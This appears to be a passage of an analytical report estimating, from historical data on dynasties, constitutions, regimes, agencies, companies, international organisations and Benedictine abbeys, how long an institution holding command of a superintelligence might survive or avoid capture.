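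*A survey of tests for exponentiality with application to historic data* gives the sample as 161 emperors. It also summarises the team's explanation that rulers face many threats but have strong protection, so only an exceptional threat ends a reign, and such threats arrive at random. The team also reported memoryless reigns for 23 Spanish, 24 Russian and 22 British monarchs, but those samples are too small to tell us much. With 22 cases, the corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov test described earlier would not detect a gap of 20 percentage points between the real survival curve and a memoryless one.

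The Chinese results for reigns and dynasties are consistent with each other. If reigns are memoryless and each succession has the same chance, q, of failing, dynasty lifespans are memoryless too, as the shape of 0.999 indicates. Dividing the mean reign of 14 years by the mean dynasty lifespan of 98 years gives a q of about 15%, so roughly one succession in seven ended a dynasty. This estimate is rough because the two lists do not cover quite the same rulers.

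A single curve for two thousand years hides large differences between periods. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World*, an unsigned web page, tabulates the political scientist Yuhua Wang's data on 249 Chinese rulers. These rulers also reigned for about 14 years on average, but the 90 who ruled during the period of division from 220 to 581 averaged 10 years, and the nine Qing emperors averaged 29.

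The Roman evidence is more disputed. Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood (2007), in *Brittle power*, concluded that Roman reigns were also memoryless, and so ended without a build-up of political or economic tension. Nikitin and Volkova (2016), in *Efficiency of Exponentiality Tests Based on a Special Property of Exponential Distribution*, thought the single test behind this conclusion was too weak. Their own tests compare every reign with every other. If reigns are memoryless and have the same mean, the longer reign should be at least nine times as long as the shorter in a fifth of all pairs, and a similar rule holds for any other ratio. The 53 reigns from Nerva to Theodosius I (96–395 CE) departed from this pattern, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002. For all 76 reigns since Augustus, the p-values were below 0.0001.

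Mixing safe and dangerous periods, like pooling unlike states, can produce this result even if no emperor's risk changed during his reign. In *Empirical likelihood-based tests for stochastic ordering*, El Barmi and McKeague (2013) looked at 70 emperors and found signs of such a mixture. Reigns were shortest in the crisis of 235–284, when civil war nearly destroyed the empire, and longest after it.

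Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2020) studied only violent deaths in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*. Of the 69 emperors up to 395, 43 died violently. The paper treats the other 26 as censored cases, meaning that something else ended the reign first. An emperor's risk of a violent death was highest just after he took power and fell until his thirteenth year, when it jumped and then fell again. According to the fitted curve, about one emperor in six would die violently within a year of taking power, and 44% would within five years. Few emperors ruled for thirteen years, so the jump may be due to chance. The best curve for all 175 emperors down to the fall of Constantinople in 1453 needed four such changes of direction, which makes it too flexible to predict much about any other list of emperors.

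The early danger is more believable and may help explain why total reign lengths can look memoryless. Violence threatens new rulers most, while illness and old age threaten long-serving ones, so the total risk may stay roughly constant during a reign. Ending human ageing would remove only the later risk. If the Roman pattern is general, a plan that replaces its commander every few years would repeat the most dangerous part of a reign each time.

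### What succession rules did

A ruler without an agreed heir cannot promise his supporters that anyone will reward them after his death, so they prepare for a struggle and may strike first. Naming an heir creates a different danger, because the heir gains from the ruler's death and can gather followers while he waits. The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, inheritance by the eldest son, reduces both dangers because everybody knows who comes next and the son is usually young enough to wait.

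In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war. They compared primogeniture with election, in which nobles usually chose a member of the royal family, and with agnatic seniority, in which the ruler's brothers came before his sons.

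| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Mean reign (years) | Chance of 200 years without a deposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 20% |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 0.002% |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | below 0.001% |

The last column applies the chain formula, using the share deposed as q. Its figures are too pessimistic because depositions came in clusters. A monarch whose predecessor had fallen to domestic opponents had an 80% higher hazard of being deposed, so periods without a deposition lasted longer than the formula implies. But even under the best rule, most monarchies would probably have had at least one deposition in two centuries.

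Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture. To reduce this problem, Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the same state, since 12 states changed their succession rule. In this comparison, the hazard of deposition was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election, close to the 75% in their simplest comparison across all states. Fixed features such as geography cannot explain that difference, but it could still arise if strong kings changed the law at favourable moments. The coding may also slightly overstate primogeniture's advantage. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a new law only after a succession had followed it and the new ruler had survived a year, so a law that failed this first test was never coded as primogeniture.

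The evidence on civil war is similar. Opalo (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes a study of 28 European states over 800 years, which found that the risk of civil war rose substantially after monarchs died naturally. Political trouble seldom determines the timing of a natural death, so the succession itself probably caused the increase. The study also found that wars of succession became much rarer when hereditary monarchy replaced election.

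Primogeniture's effect on whole states is harder to judge. Of the 19 states in Kokkonen and Sundell's data that always had primogeniture, ten survived to 1800, and foreign conquest ended only one of the other nine. All 11 states that never had it lost their independence, nine of them to conquerors. But at least five of those nine, including Serbia and the Byzantine Empire, lay in the path of the Ottomans, who might have conquered them under any succession rule. For the first two or three centuries after a state adopted primogeniture, foreign enemies were more likely to depose its monarchs, perhaps because birth put inexperienced or incompetent men on the throne.

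Hereditary rule also depends on having heirs. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, by Kokkonen and Sundell, argues that the Catholic Church's insistence on monogamy helps explain why Europe adopted primogeniture, because it left fewer sons to compete. Monogamy also made it more likely that a family would die out. Chinese emperors had seven sons on average, according to *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*. If each son has an even chance of outliving his father, a king with two sons has a 25% chance of outliving both, and an emperor with seven has a less than 1% chance of outliving them all. Chinese dynasties still failed at about one succession in seven, so a lack of sons cannot have been the main cause.

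Elections were less dangerous where the office had less power. Madarász and colleagues list 67 doges, the elected heads of the Venetian republic, from 1354 until its fall in 1797. Their median age at election was 70, and their median reign was six years. At a q of 5%, the republic would have had about a 3% chance of surviving that many successions. The doge shared power with several councils, one of which had Marino Faliero beheaded in 1355 for plotting to make himself prince. Venice is a famous case because it lasted, so it cannot show how often such arrangements work, but it does show that a state can survive frequent changes of ruler.

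### What survived in the longest-lived houses

The Ottoman family reigned for more than 600 years, until 1922, without adopting primogeniture. Soldiers and officials deposed many sultans but always replaced them with a relative, so the dynasty was far more secure than any individual sultan. In France, every king from Hugh Capet in 987 to the abolition of the monarchy in 1792 belonged to one male line. That is one dynasty of 805 years, or three shorter ones if one counts the Valois and Bourbon branches separately. The English crown is older than either dynasty, but it has passed through several families.

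Japan's imperial house has lasted the longest. Tradition dates it to 660 BCE, but historians generally trust the list of emperors only from about the sixth century CE. The official list has 97 successions from Kinmei's accession in 539 to Naruhito's in 2019. The average reign was about 15 years, close to the Chinese figure. If q had been 5%, the house would have had a 0.7% chance of surviving this long. At the Chinese rate of 15%, the chance would have been about one in seven million, so luck alone would be a poor explanation.

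The family line survived, though the throne sometimes passed to distant cousins, and two rival branches claimed it between 1336 and 1392. The emperors kept their title but lost their power. From the ninth century, regents from the Fujiwara family often governed in the emperor's name, and from 1185 to 1868 military rulers called shoguns usually held most of the power. The 1947 constitution makes the emperor a symbol of the state with no powers of government.

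The three shogunates lasted roughly 150, 235 and 265 years, so none reached 300 either. For more than a century, the Hōjō family controlled the first shogunate as regents, while the shogun and the emperor kept their titles.

Japan's imperial house may have lasted partly because it had so little power. Shoguns could govern without the emperor and wanted him to confer their title, so they had little reason to abolish the throne. An office that commanded a superintelligence would not have that protection, so the shogunates are a closer comparison.

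## How long constitutions and modern regimes have lasted

Japan has never amended the 1947 constitution that made its emperor a symbol. At 79 years, the text has lasted about four times as long as a typical national constitution. An institution in command of a superintelligence would also need a founding text that sets out who gives the orders and how somebody else can take over, as well as a regime that keeps to that text. The data on constitutions and regimes cover little more than two centuries, but the dates are far more precise than those for ancient states.

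### Nineteen years or nine

The main study of constitutional lifespans is *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. According to its publisher's blurb, only half of constitutions last more than nine years. The University of Illinois's description of the book is otherwise the same but gives the figure as nineteen years.

The correct figure is 19 years. The book's last chapter, *Conclusion* (2012 in the online edition), gives this as the predicted life expectancy of constitutions since 1789, and Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire after the same period. The figure of nine may be a misprint or left over from earlier work. An early draft, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2006), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reported a mean of 14.9 years and a median of eight.

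Those early figures look like plain averages of recorded durations. A year later, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) used a survival model that allows for constitutions still in force, and the median rose to 18 years. The sample contained 792 constitutions from independent states between 1789 and 2006, excluding the United Kingdom. Governments had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. A constitution was counted as ended when a government suspended it or adopted a new one without following the old one's amendment procedure. The sample includes only the last event in each calendar year, so it misses a handful of constitutions that did not last until 31 December of the year they were adopted.

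The 2007 draft also gives a mean of 17 years, which is odd because the mean is normally well above the median. The draft's mean most likely counts constitutions still in force as if they had ended at their present age. If so, the 792 constitutions were observed for about 13,500 years in total. Dividing that total by the 600 that ended gives a mean of 22 years.

About 7% of constitutions end before they are two years old, and 19% reach the age of 50. This works out to an average risk of 3.9% a year up to age 18 and 3.0% a year from then until 50. The draft's more detailed curve has two peaks, around ages 10 and 35, while the book's has only one. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), a blog post by Elkins, quotes a passage in which the risk peaks at 27 per 1,000 constitutions at age 15 and falls to 20 per 1,000 by age 50.

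These rates are too low to fit a median of 19 years. Even if the risk had been at its peak every year, 60% of constitutions would have lasted 19 years. For the median to be 19, an average of about 36 in every 1,000 constitutions would have to end each year. Smoothing may have flattened the curve, so it shows how the risk changes over time more reliably than how large the risk is.

Scheffer and colleagues found that states were safest in their early decades. A constitution, by contrast, is at high risk from the start and becomes somewhat safer if it survives. Some of this decline in risk may come from pooling stable and unstable countries, as it can with states.

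Very few constitutions would last the 200 years that Goertzel allowed an AI Nanny. If 19% reach the age of 50 and the risk of ending then stays at 2% a year, about 1% reach 200. If the risk were instead constant from the start, with a median lifespan of 19 years, 0.07% would reach 200. Both figures are extrapolations, since hardly any constitutions were adopted long enough ago to have reached that age. Sweden's lasted 165 years before parliament replaced it in 1974.

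According to the 2007 draft, constitutions have lasted an average of 32 years in Western Europe, 19 in Asia, 12.4 in Latin America and 10.2 in Africa. The overall average fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since, and newer constitutions remained more fragile after the team allowed for wars, coups and other risks.

### Survival by amendment

Norway's constitution dates from May 1814. It has survived a union with Sweden, independence in 1905 and five years of German occupation. Parliament has amended it several hundred times. The original text barred Jews from the country, a ban that parliament lifted in 1851. Women gained the vote on the same terms as men in 1913. In 2014 parliament added a chapter on human rights and modernised the language. Parliament can pass an amendment only with a two-thirds majority and only after an election has followed the proposal, so a temporary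 majority cannot rewrite the rules.

This fits the strongest result in the 2007 draft. Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's formal amendment procedure, and how often countries with such procedures had made amendments, to estimate how easy it was to amend. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. This implies that the harder one's yearly risk of ending was almost six times as high.

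Part of this effect follows from how a constitution's death is defined. South Korea has had six republics, each with a thoroughly revised constitution, but it made the revisions through the existing amendment procedure. A country with a more rigid procedure would have had to violate that procedure to make the same changes, and a coder would have recorded a death. The distinction between amending and replacing a constitution usually tracks how much changed. Across 92 features of the texts, a new constitution has a correlation of 0.53 with its predecessor, compared with 0.98 for a text before and after a year with amendments. But several hundred small changes can add up to a different system of government.

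*The Endurance of State Constitutions* (Friedman 2014) summarises the book's account under three headings: inclusion (how widely people took part in writing and approving the text), flexibility, and specificity (how much the text covers and in how much detail). In the 2007 results, approval by a referendum or an elected convention lengthened a constitution's life in democracies but not in autocracies, where the public has little real say. Courts with the power to review laws also helped, perhaps because judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it. Long constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, although the team had expected them to be more brittle.

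Friedman applies this account to New Hampshire. The state's first constitution, which the legislature wrote in 1776 without asking the voters, had no way to amend it and lasted eight years. Town meetings rejected several drafts of the second constitution before approving one that required a new convention every seven years to consider changes. That constitution took effect in 1784 and is still in force. Friedman calls the exercise anecdotal, and one state cannot test a theory, especially since the US Constitution has lasted almost as long despite being very hard to amend.

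Elkins and colleagues attribute most constitutional deaths to the ambitions of the executive. A leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids can give up, change the text lawfully, or set it aside. The choice depends on how easy the text is to change and whether other people would unite to defend it. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. Few people were ready to defend the three-year-old text, and in 1937 Vargas declared it void and issued another. Later presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia who also wanted re-election had their term limits changed by amendment, so the constitutions survived.

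An easily amended charter would probably last longer, but that may be of little value in an institution that commands a superintelligence, because the commander could use the amendment procedure to remove the limits on his own power. Norway requires an election between the proposal of an amendment and the vote on it, which is one way to make a charter adaptable without leaving its amendment to the people it restrains.

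### Two thousand regimes since 1789

Constitutions and regimes often fall together, but not always. About half of new constitutions come into force within three years of a large shift towards or away from democracy. The Dominican Republic wrote 29 constitutions between 1844 and 2007, but according to Elkins and colleagues, its government stayed authoritarian through most of those changes. Chile, by contrast, kept General Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with large amendments, after it returned to democracy. Norway's constitution has outlived several regimes as Djuve, Knutsen and Wig define them, because they count extending the vote from men to all adults as enough to end a regime.

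The Historical Regimes Data contain more than 2,000 regimes from 197 polities between 1789 and 2016, according to the 2020 article by Djuve and colleagues. Regimes' lifespans vary widely. In the blog post *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig put the average life of a Bolivian regime since 1825 at four and a half years, and cite Oman's sultanate as a regime that has survived for centuries without major interruption.

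The list of polities in the 2018 version by Djuve and colleagues gives a rough worldwide average rate of regime breakdown. The years covered for each polity since 1789 add up to about 29,000. If each of the 173 polities that existed in 2016 still had one living regime, around 1,800 regimes had ended by then. That is one breakdown for every 16 years of observation, or a hazard of about 6% a year. If the hazard were constant, the median regime would last 11 years, and only 4% would reach 50.

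The average depends heavily on the threshold for a breakdown. Where the two data sets overlap, the Autocratic Regimes Data Set has little more than half as many regimes, so its threshold would give an average closer to 30 years. Assuming a constant hazard is also too simple, because new regimes tend to be more fragile than established ones. The average therefore understates the prospects of a regime that has already lasted 50 years and overstates those of a new one.

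People inside the state end regimes much more often than popular revolutions do. The largest single category of breakdown is "other guided transformation", in which the people in power change the regime without liberalising it, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic or altering the rules of succession. Guided liberalisation is a separate category. Coups form the largest group if military coups are combined with those by courtiers, party members and other civilians. In the blog post, Djuve and colleagues attribute roughly half of all breakdowns to coups and foreign interventions together, and only 5% to popular revolts. Natural deaths and assassinations of leaders are the rarest categories. Most modern regimes have had some way to replace a dead leader, unlike the many dynasties that a disputed succession brought down.

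Djuve (2021) finds in the doctoral thesis *Regime Transitions Revisited* that incumbents lead most transitions towards democracy and also dominate recent transitions away from it. In Belarus, for example, Alexander Lukashenko used constitutional amendments in 1996 to consolidate personal rule. Takeovers of this kind were most common where limits on the executive were of medium strength. Djuve argues that such limits are strict enough to give a leader a reason to remove them but too weak to stop him from trying. If this also holds for an institution that commands a superintelligence, adding a few weak checks to a powerful office could make capture more likely.

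The risk of breakdown follows a similar pattern across levels of democracy. Djuve and colleagues scored democracy from 0 to 1 and estimated its effect on that risk, controlling for income, economic growth, population and the regime's age. In their main estimates for 1789–2014, the risk is highest at a score of about 0.3. A regime with that score has roughly twice the odds of breaking down in a given year as one at 0, and about 18 times the odds of one at 0.9. Half-open regimes may be too weak to suppress their opponents and too closed to give them a peaceful route to power. Poverty and slow growth were also associated with more breakdowns, though the effect of income was less certain in comparisons within countries.

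### Waves of breakdown

The yearly risk of a regime breaking down has changed a great deal over time. About 20% of regimes broke down in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe, and almost as many did in the years just after each world war. Between 1880 and the First World War, only 1% to 5% broke down each year.

Djuve and colleagues found the turning points by fitting a model that divides the two centuries into periods with different average breakdown rates. They tried two to five turning points, and four fitted best. Breakdowns were frequent from 1798 to 1881 and from 1913 to 1995, and a calmer period followed each time. The second calmer period had lasted about two decades when the data ended.

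Individual causes also came in waves. Coups were frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, in the 1930s, and again in the 1960s and 1970s. Popular uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and by the 2010s they were almost as common again. Djuve and colleagues warn against concluding from the recent decline in coups that they are a thing of the past, a conclusion that a planner in 1900 could also have drawn.

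Two waves are too few to predict a third, but they show that regimes tend to fall together, as did the empires that fell to the Medes and Persians. Several commanding institutions in different countries would therefore be less reliable backups for one another than a calculation that assumes independent risks implies.

Djuve's *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a paper for a 2025 conference, uses the same data to train machine-learning models that give monthly forecasts of breakdown for every country, up to three years ahead. Separate models cover coups, self-coups, popular uprisings and liberalisation guided by incumbents. These models start from the predictors in the 2020 article. Djuve compares them with models built around particular themes, then combines models into a final forecast. Detailed knowledge of a country's economy and institutions can help over three years, but a planner who needs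 a forecast for 200 years cannot know what either will be like for most of that time.

### Autocracies by type

A single commander, a junta or a ruling party could hold command, and all three have ruled modern states. In their Autocratic Regimes Data Set, Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz sorted 280 regimes from 1946 to 2010 by who controlled policy and appointments. The main types are rule by a dominant party, the military as an institution, one person, or a royal family.

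Military regimes have been the shortest-lived, lasting less than ten years on average. Dominant-party regimes have averaged more than twenty, and personalist regimes fall between the two. Monarchies have also been durable, though the royal houses still ruling in 1946 had already outlasted many others. The usual explanation for why military regimes end sooner than dominant-party regimes is that officers can return to military service with their careers intact, and often prefer to when they disagree, while party members lose almost everything if the party loses power.

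These averages may overstate how much the type of ruler matters. Researchers have found no robust difference in duration between military and single-party rule after allowing for how democratic each regime was. Many of the longest-lived party regimes were still in power when the data ended, so an average that counts only regimes that had ended would understate how long party regimes last.

Only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought down the regime. When an autocracy did fall, for whatever reason, another autocracy replaced it more than half the time. If such a regime commanded a superintelligence, its fall would usually pass command to a new unelected group.

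### Two models of political lifetimes

Lists of constitutions and regimes count many changes as ends. Klimm (2022), in *Quantifying the 'End of History' through a Bayesian Markov-Chain Approach*, instead estimates how long countries keep the same type of government and finds much longer lifetimes, with medians of 244 years for full democracies and 69 years for full autocracies.

A Markov chain is a model in which something moves between a fixed set of states, and the chance of each move depends only on the present state. Here the states are levels of democracy. Klimm used records for 1800 to 2018 to estimate the yearly chance of moving from each level to every other, then calculated survival curves from these chances. Spells that had not ended by 2018 still add years of observation, so they cause no special difficulty.

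The table compares these medians with the earlier ones. Its last column assumes a constant hazard.

| Unit | What counts as an end | Median life (years) | Share lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime | Substantial change in the rules for choosing leaders | about 11 | below 0.001% |
| Constitution | Suspension, or replacement outside the amendment procedure | 19 | 0.07% |
| Full autocracy | Change in the type of government | 69 | 13% |
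| Full democracy | Change in the type of government | 244 | 57% |

Most of the difference comes from the third kind of end. When one junta overthrows another, a regime ends but the country may remain just as autocratic. Klimm's figure for autocracies therefore describes how long a country stays under autocratic rule, possibly through several sets of rulers. A planner who cares who holds command should use the regime figure.

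The 244-year figure for democracies is longer than the period the data cover, so nobody has observed a group of full democracies long enough to see half of them end. The model estimates the figure by combining many shorter spells, a large share of them in rich countries since 1945. It also assumes that a country's chance of leaving a level doesn't depend on how long it has been there. If young regimes are more fragile, the model overestimates how long a new institution will last and underestimates how much longer an old one will.

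Uhlig and co-authors (2026) reach a different picture. They find that the time countries stay in one political configuration has a heavy tail, with an exponent near 1. In a tail of this kind, the share of stays that last at least t years falls as a power of t:

S(t) ≈ (t₀/t)^a,

where t₀ is the age at which the pattern begins and a is the exponent. When a is 1, half of the configurations that have reached any age beyond t₀ go on to reach twice that age. One that has lasted 20 years has an even chance of reaching 40, and one that has lasted 200 has an even chance of reaching 400. The hazard is a/t, so it falls from 5% a year at age 20 to 0.5% at age 200.

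The mean lifespan exists only if the exponent a is greater than 1. If a is exactly 1 and every stay lasts at least a year, the average is 5.6 years when stays are capped at 100 years and 7.9 when they are capped at 1,000. The average grows without bound as the cap rises, because very rare, very long stays contribute so much to it. When a is near 1, the data may not show whether a mean exists. This matters less for a plan with a fixed term. With the same one-year minimum, 0.65% of stays reach 200 years if a is 0.95, and 0.38% do if it is 1.05.

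Censoring is a bigger problem here than in a Markov chain, because the tail depends on the longest stays, many of which are unfinished. If censoring isn't corrected for, the tail looks too thin. Even after correction, two centuries of data cannot confirm that the same power law holds at 500 or 1,000 years, as a projection from it would assume.

Pooling unlike countries could reconcile the two models. Suppose that every country has its own constant hazard, and that these hazards are spread evenly between zero and some maximum m. The share of all stays that last at least t years is then

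S(t) = (1 − exp(−mt))/(mt),

which for large t is almost exactly 1/(mt), a heavy tail with an exponent of 1. No country in this example becomes more stable with age, so a new council could not count on becoming safer merely by surviving. It would have the prospects of Oman or of Bolivia from the start, and its founders might not know which.

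## How long churches, agencies, international bodies and companies have lasted

The institution in command of a superintelligence could be a trust, a council, an international agency or a company instead of a government. Researchers have measured how long such bodies last, and most have ended much sooner than states do. Benedictine abbeys are an exception and have lasted longer than the average empire.

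### US government agencies

In the 1970s the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that only about 15% of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. That is a hazard rate of about 0.3% a year, close to the rate for Ciliberti's empires.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, replied that Kaufman's sample favoured durable agencies. It missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, and it covered only the executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones. Lewis used the government's official manual to trace 426 agencies that began between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. The article gives this share as 62%, but the correct figure is 59%, as reported in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies had existed for about 6,550 years in total, so their hazard was 3.8%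 a year, nearly twelve times the rate in Kaufman's sample. At 3.8% a year, half would end within 18 years.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of an agency's end. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis's figure therefore mostly reflects agencies that were replaced rather than destroyed.

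Changes of government were a major cause of ag

encies ending. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the one in office when it began. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled both Congress and the presidency when the agency was created and the other party now controlled both. War multiplied the risk by about two and a half. Agencies that Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action, because a president could not abolish them alone.

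Lewis points out that politicians often try to protect a policy by designing an insulated agency to run it, but this achieves little if a later government can abolish the agency. An institution that one government set up to command a superintelligence would have the same weakness, unless it used the superintelligence to resist abolition.

### Listed companies

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within a decade, whatever their line of business, and the yearly risk of disappearing hardly depended on a company's age. The estimated half-life is 10 to 12 years, or 7 if companies that outlasted the study are left out.

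Daepp and colleagues measured a company's life from its first sales report in their database to its last. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the endings, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused only 8%. If companies could end only through bankruptcy or liquidation, and those risks stayed constant, their half-life would be about 150 years. A company that commanded a superintelligence might never go bankrupt, but an acquisition could still put someone else in command.

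A constant hazard also fails to describe very old companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries, and Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, operated from 578 to 2006. Many of the oldest companies are family businesses that never sold shares to the public, so they may belong in a different reference class. Survival also varies with when a company was founded. *On the Mortality of Companies*, which follows companies from their founding, reports that start-ups from 1947–54 disappeared faster than those founded since 1994.

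### International organisations since 1815

An international agency is a more obvious candidate for command of a superintelligence. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2018) lists 561 organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, and some of the others existed but did nothing. Those that ended lasted 23 years on average, but this understates life expectancy because it leaves out the organisations that still existed.

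The death rates for each decade are more useful. About 19% of the existing organisations ended in the 1910s, 25% in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, but only 5% in the 1980s. The rate rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. An organisation that faced the average risk in every decade from 1910 to 2009 would have had a 16% chance of surviving all 100 years.

The oldest organisations did better than that, with 11 of the 24 founded before 1900 still operating in 2015. This fits Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that the risk of ending is highest in the first three decades and levels off at around age 50. But the early organisations also worked in fields where organisations are less likely to end. In the statistical model, a security organisation was nearly four times as likely as a technical or scientific one to end in a given year without a merger or a successor.

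The First World War shows the same difference. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it. These included both security organisations and 6 of the 10 economic ones, but only 2 of the 19 technical ones. The survivors averaged 14 member states, compared with 7 for those that ended, but were hardly any older.

Nearly half of the 218 endings were handovers or mergers. In 61 cases a successor took over at least some of the organisation's functions, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and in 40 the organisation merged with or joined another. All these bodies depended on their members. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation's risk of ending rises with the share of member states that leave, and *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause.

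### Benedictine abbeys

Rost, Inauen and colleagues (2008), in *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*, collected dates for all 133 Benedictine abbeys of monks that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. They counted from the year 1000, and if an abbey closed completely and later reopened, they treated it as two foundations. This gave 150 foundations with an average life of 463 years, which the 2010 journal version rounds to almost 500.

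Outside force closed 79 of the 150 abbeys, mostly during the Reformation and the secularisation of the early nineteenth century, when governments confiscated church property. Another 40 closed through internal failure. Of these, 20 were mismanaged, 11 became collegiate churches, whose members could own property, and 9 lost control of their affairs, sometimes through a hostile takeover by a bishop or another abbey. Six closed voluntarily, and 25 were still open in 2008.

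Rost and colleagues conclude that only about a quarter of the abbeys failed internally, but the share is about a third among those that have closed. Their classification of the causes is also debatable. Several abbeys that the study counts as mismanaged ran out of novices after the Reformation had made monastic life unpopular. Conversely, they concede that excessive wealth or a bad reputation may have helped provoke closures that they attribute to outside force.

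Starting in the year 1000 makes the record look better because it leaves out a dangerous period. Hungarian raids had closed six of the abbeys around 900, and the analysis excludes 14 of the 133 entirely.

The closures were far from independent of one another. Nearly 50 of the 79 closures imposed from outside fell in 1802 and 1803, when German princes were taking church lands to make up for territory they had lost to France. About seven in ten of the abbeys then open closed in those two years. An abbey's survival depended much more on which government ruled its land than on how well the monks ran the abbey.

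The table gives a rough hazard for each kind of body and assumes that it stays constant.

| Body | Ends per year | Share lasting 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 5.8% | 0.001% |
| US agencies created 1946–97 | 3.8% | 0.05% |
| International organisations, 1910–2009 | 1.9% | 2% |
| US agencies that existed in 1923 | 0.3% | 52% |
| Benedictine abbeys | 0.18% | 70% |
| Benedictine abbeys, internal failure only | 0.06% | 89% |

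Only the abbeys have a record much longer than 200 years. The table probably understates how long international organisations last if they survive their early decades.

### The papacy, Venice, universities and chartered companies

Discussions of long-lived institutions usually turn to a few famous cases, which cannot give a base rate but do show what protected each one.

The papacy is the oldest of these institutions. The Church's official list contains 266 successions from Saint Peter to Leo XIV. If each succession had carried a 1% chance of ending the office, the papacy would have had a 7% chance of surviving them all. Catholic rulers protected the popes partly because they wanted papal approval for their own rule, but they also took control of the office when it suited them. Emperor Henry III removed three rival claimants in 1046 and installed his own candidate. In 1303 agents of the French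 king seized Pope Boniface VIII, and from 1309 to 1377 the popes lived mostly in Avignon, under strong French influence. Between 1378 and 1417, two and later three men claimed to be pope at the same time.

The popes also ruled a state in central Italy for more than a thousand years. Italy took what was left of it in 1870, within weeks of the French troops protecting Rome leaving. The papacy survived because its authority over Catholics did not depend on that territory and could not be taken by force.

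Weakness is a poorer explanation for Venice's survival, because the city was rich and worth seizing. The lagoon and a strong navy kept enemies out, and councils of nobles limited the doge's power. But from 1297 the families in the Great Council largely closed it to newcomers, so the republic survived under the control of a hereditary class. Venice never controlled the great powers on the mainland. In May 1797, with Napoleon's army threatening the city, the Great Council voted to end the republic.

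Universities had much less to take. The University of Bologna dates its founding to 1088, and teaching at Oxford began at about the same time. Popes and kings gave universities privileges because they needed trained clergy, lawyers and officials. The universities controlled degrees and endowments but no soldiers or taxes, so they had little defence against a determined ruler. In 1687 James II expelled most of the fellows of Magdalen College, Oxford, for refusing his choice of president, and he let them return a year later only because his throne was in danger. Revolutionary France abolished its universities in 1793, including the one in Paris, which was about six centuries old.

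Chartered companies come closest to a private body with the powers of a state. The Hudson's Bay Company lasted 355 years, from its royal charter in 1670 until it closed its last shops in 2025, but it held governing rights for only the first 200. Its charter covered the vast area whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. The company had few soldiers there, and Indigenous peoples kept control of most of the land. British power protected its claim against France. The company gave up the territory in 1870 and later became a chain of department stores.

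The English East India Company held far more valuable territory. It gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and built an army larger than Britain's. Parliament put its political affairs under a government board in 1784, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a great rebellion. The company had governed for 93 years, less than half as long as the Hudson's Bay Company ruled its thinly populated fur country. Two cases are weak evidence, but here the British state was quicker to take control of the more valuable territory.

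### Does a body last because it is not worth seizing?

A common lesson from such cases is that bodies last when a state protects them or when they hold too little power to be worth seizing. The record of international organisations supports this. Those that survived both world wars include the Universal Postal Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes such bodies as having great practical value but limited geopolitical consequences. The abbeys also fit, because their land made them worth closing.

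However, *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that states dissolve major organisations at considerably lower rates than minor ones, with only 21 such deaths since 1815. The powerful commissions that governed shipping on the Rhine and the Danube both survived the First World War. The Danube commission had its own ships, police and courts, collected dues, and could issue binding rules without asking its member states.

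Both commissions survived the war, but control of them changed. Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey lost their places on the Danube commission. The Rhine commission's headquarters moved from Mannheim in Germany to Strasbourg, which had just become French again, and France, Belgium, Italy and Britain joined. The victors had good reason to preserve both commissions and take them over. A body's power can therefore make it less likely to be dissolved but more likely to be captured, and a list of dissolutions shows only the first effect.

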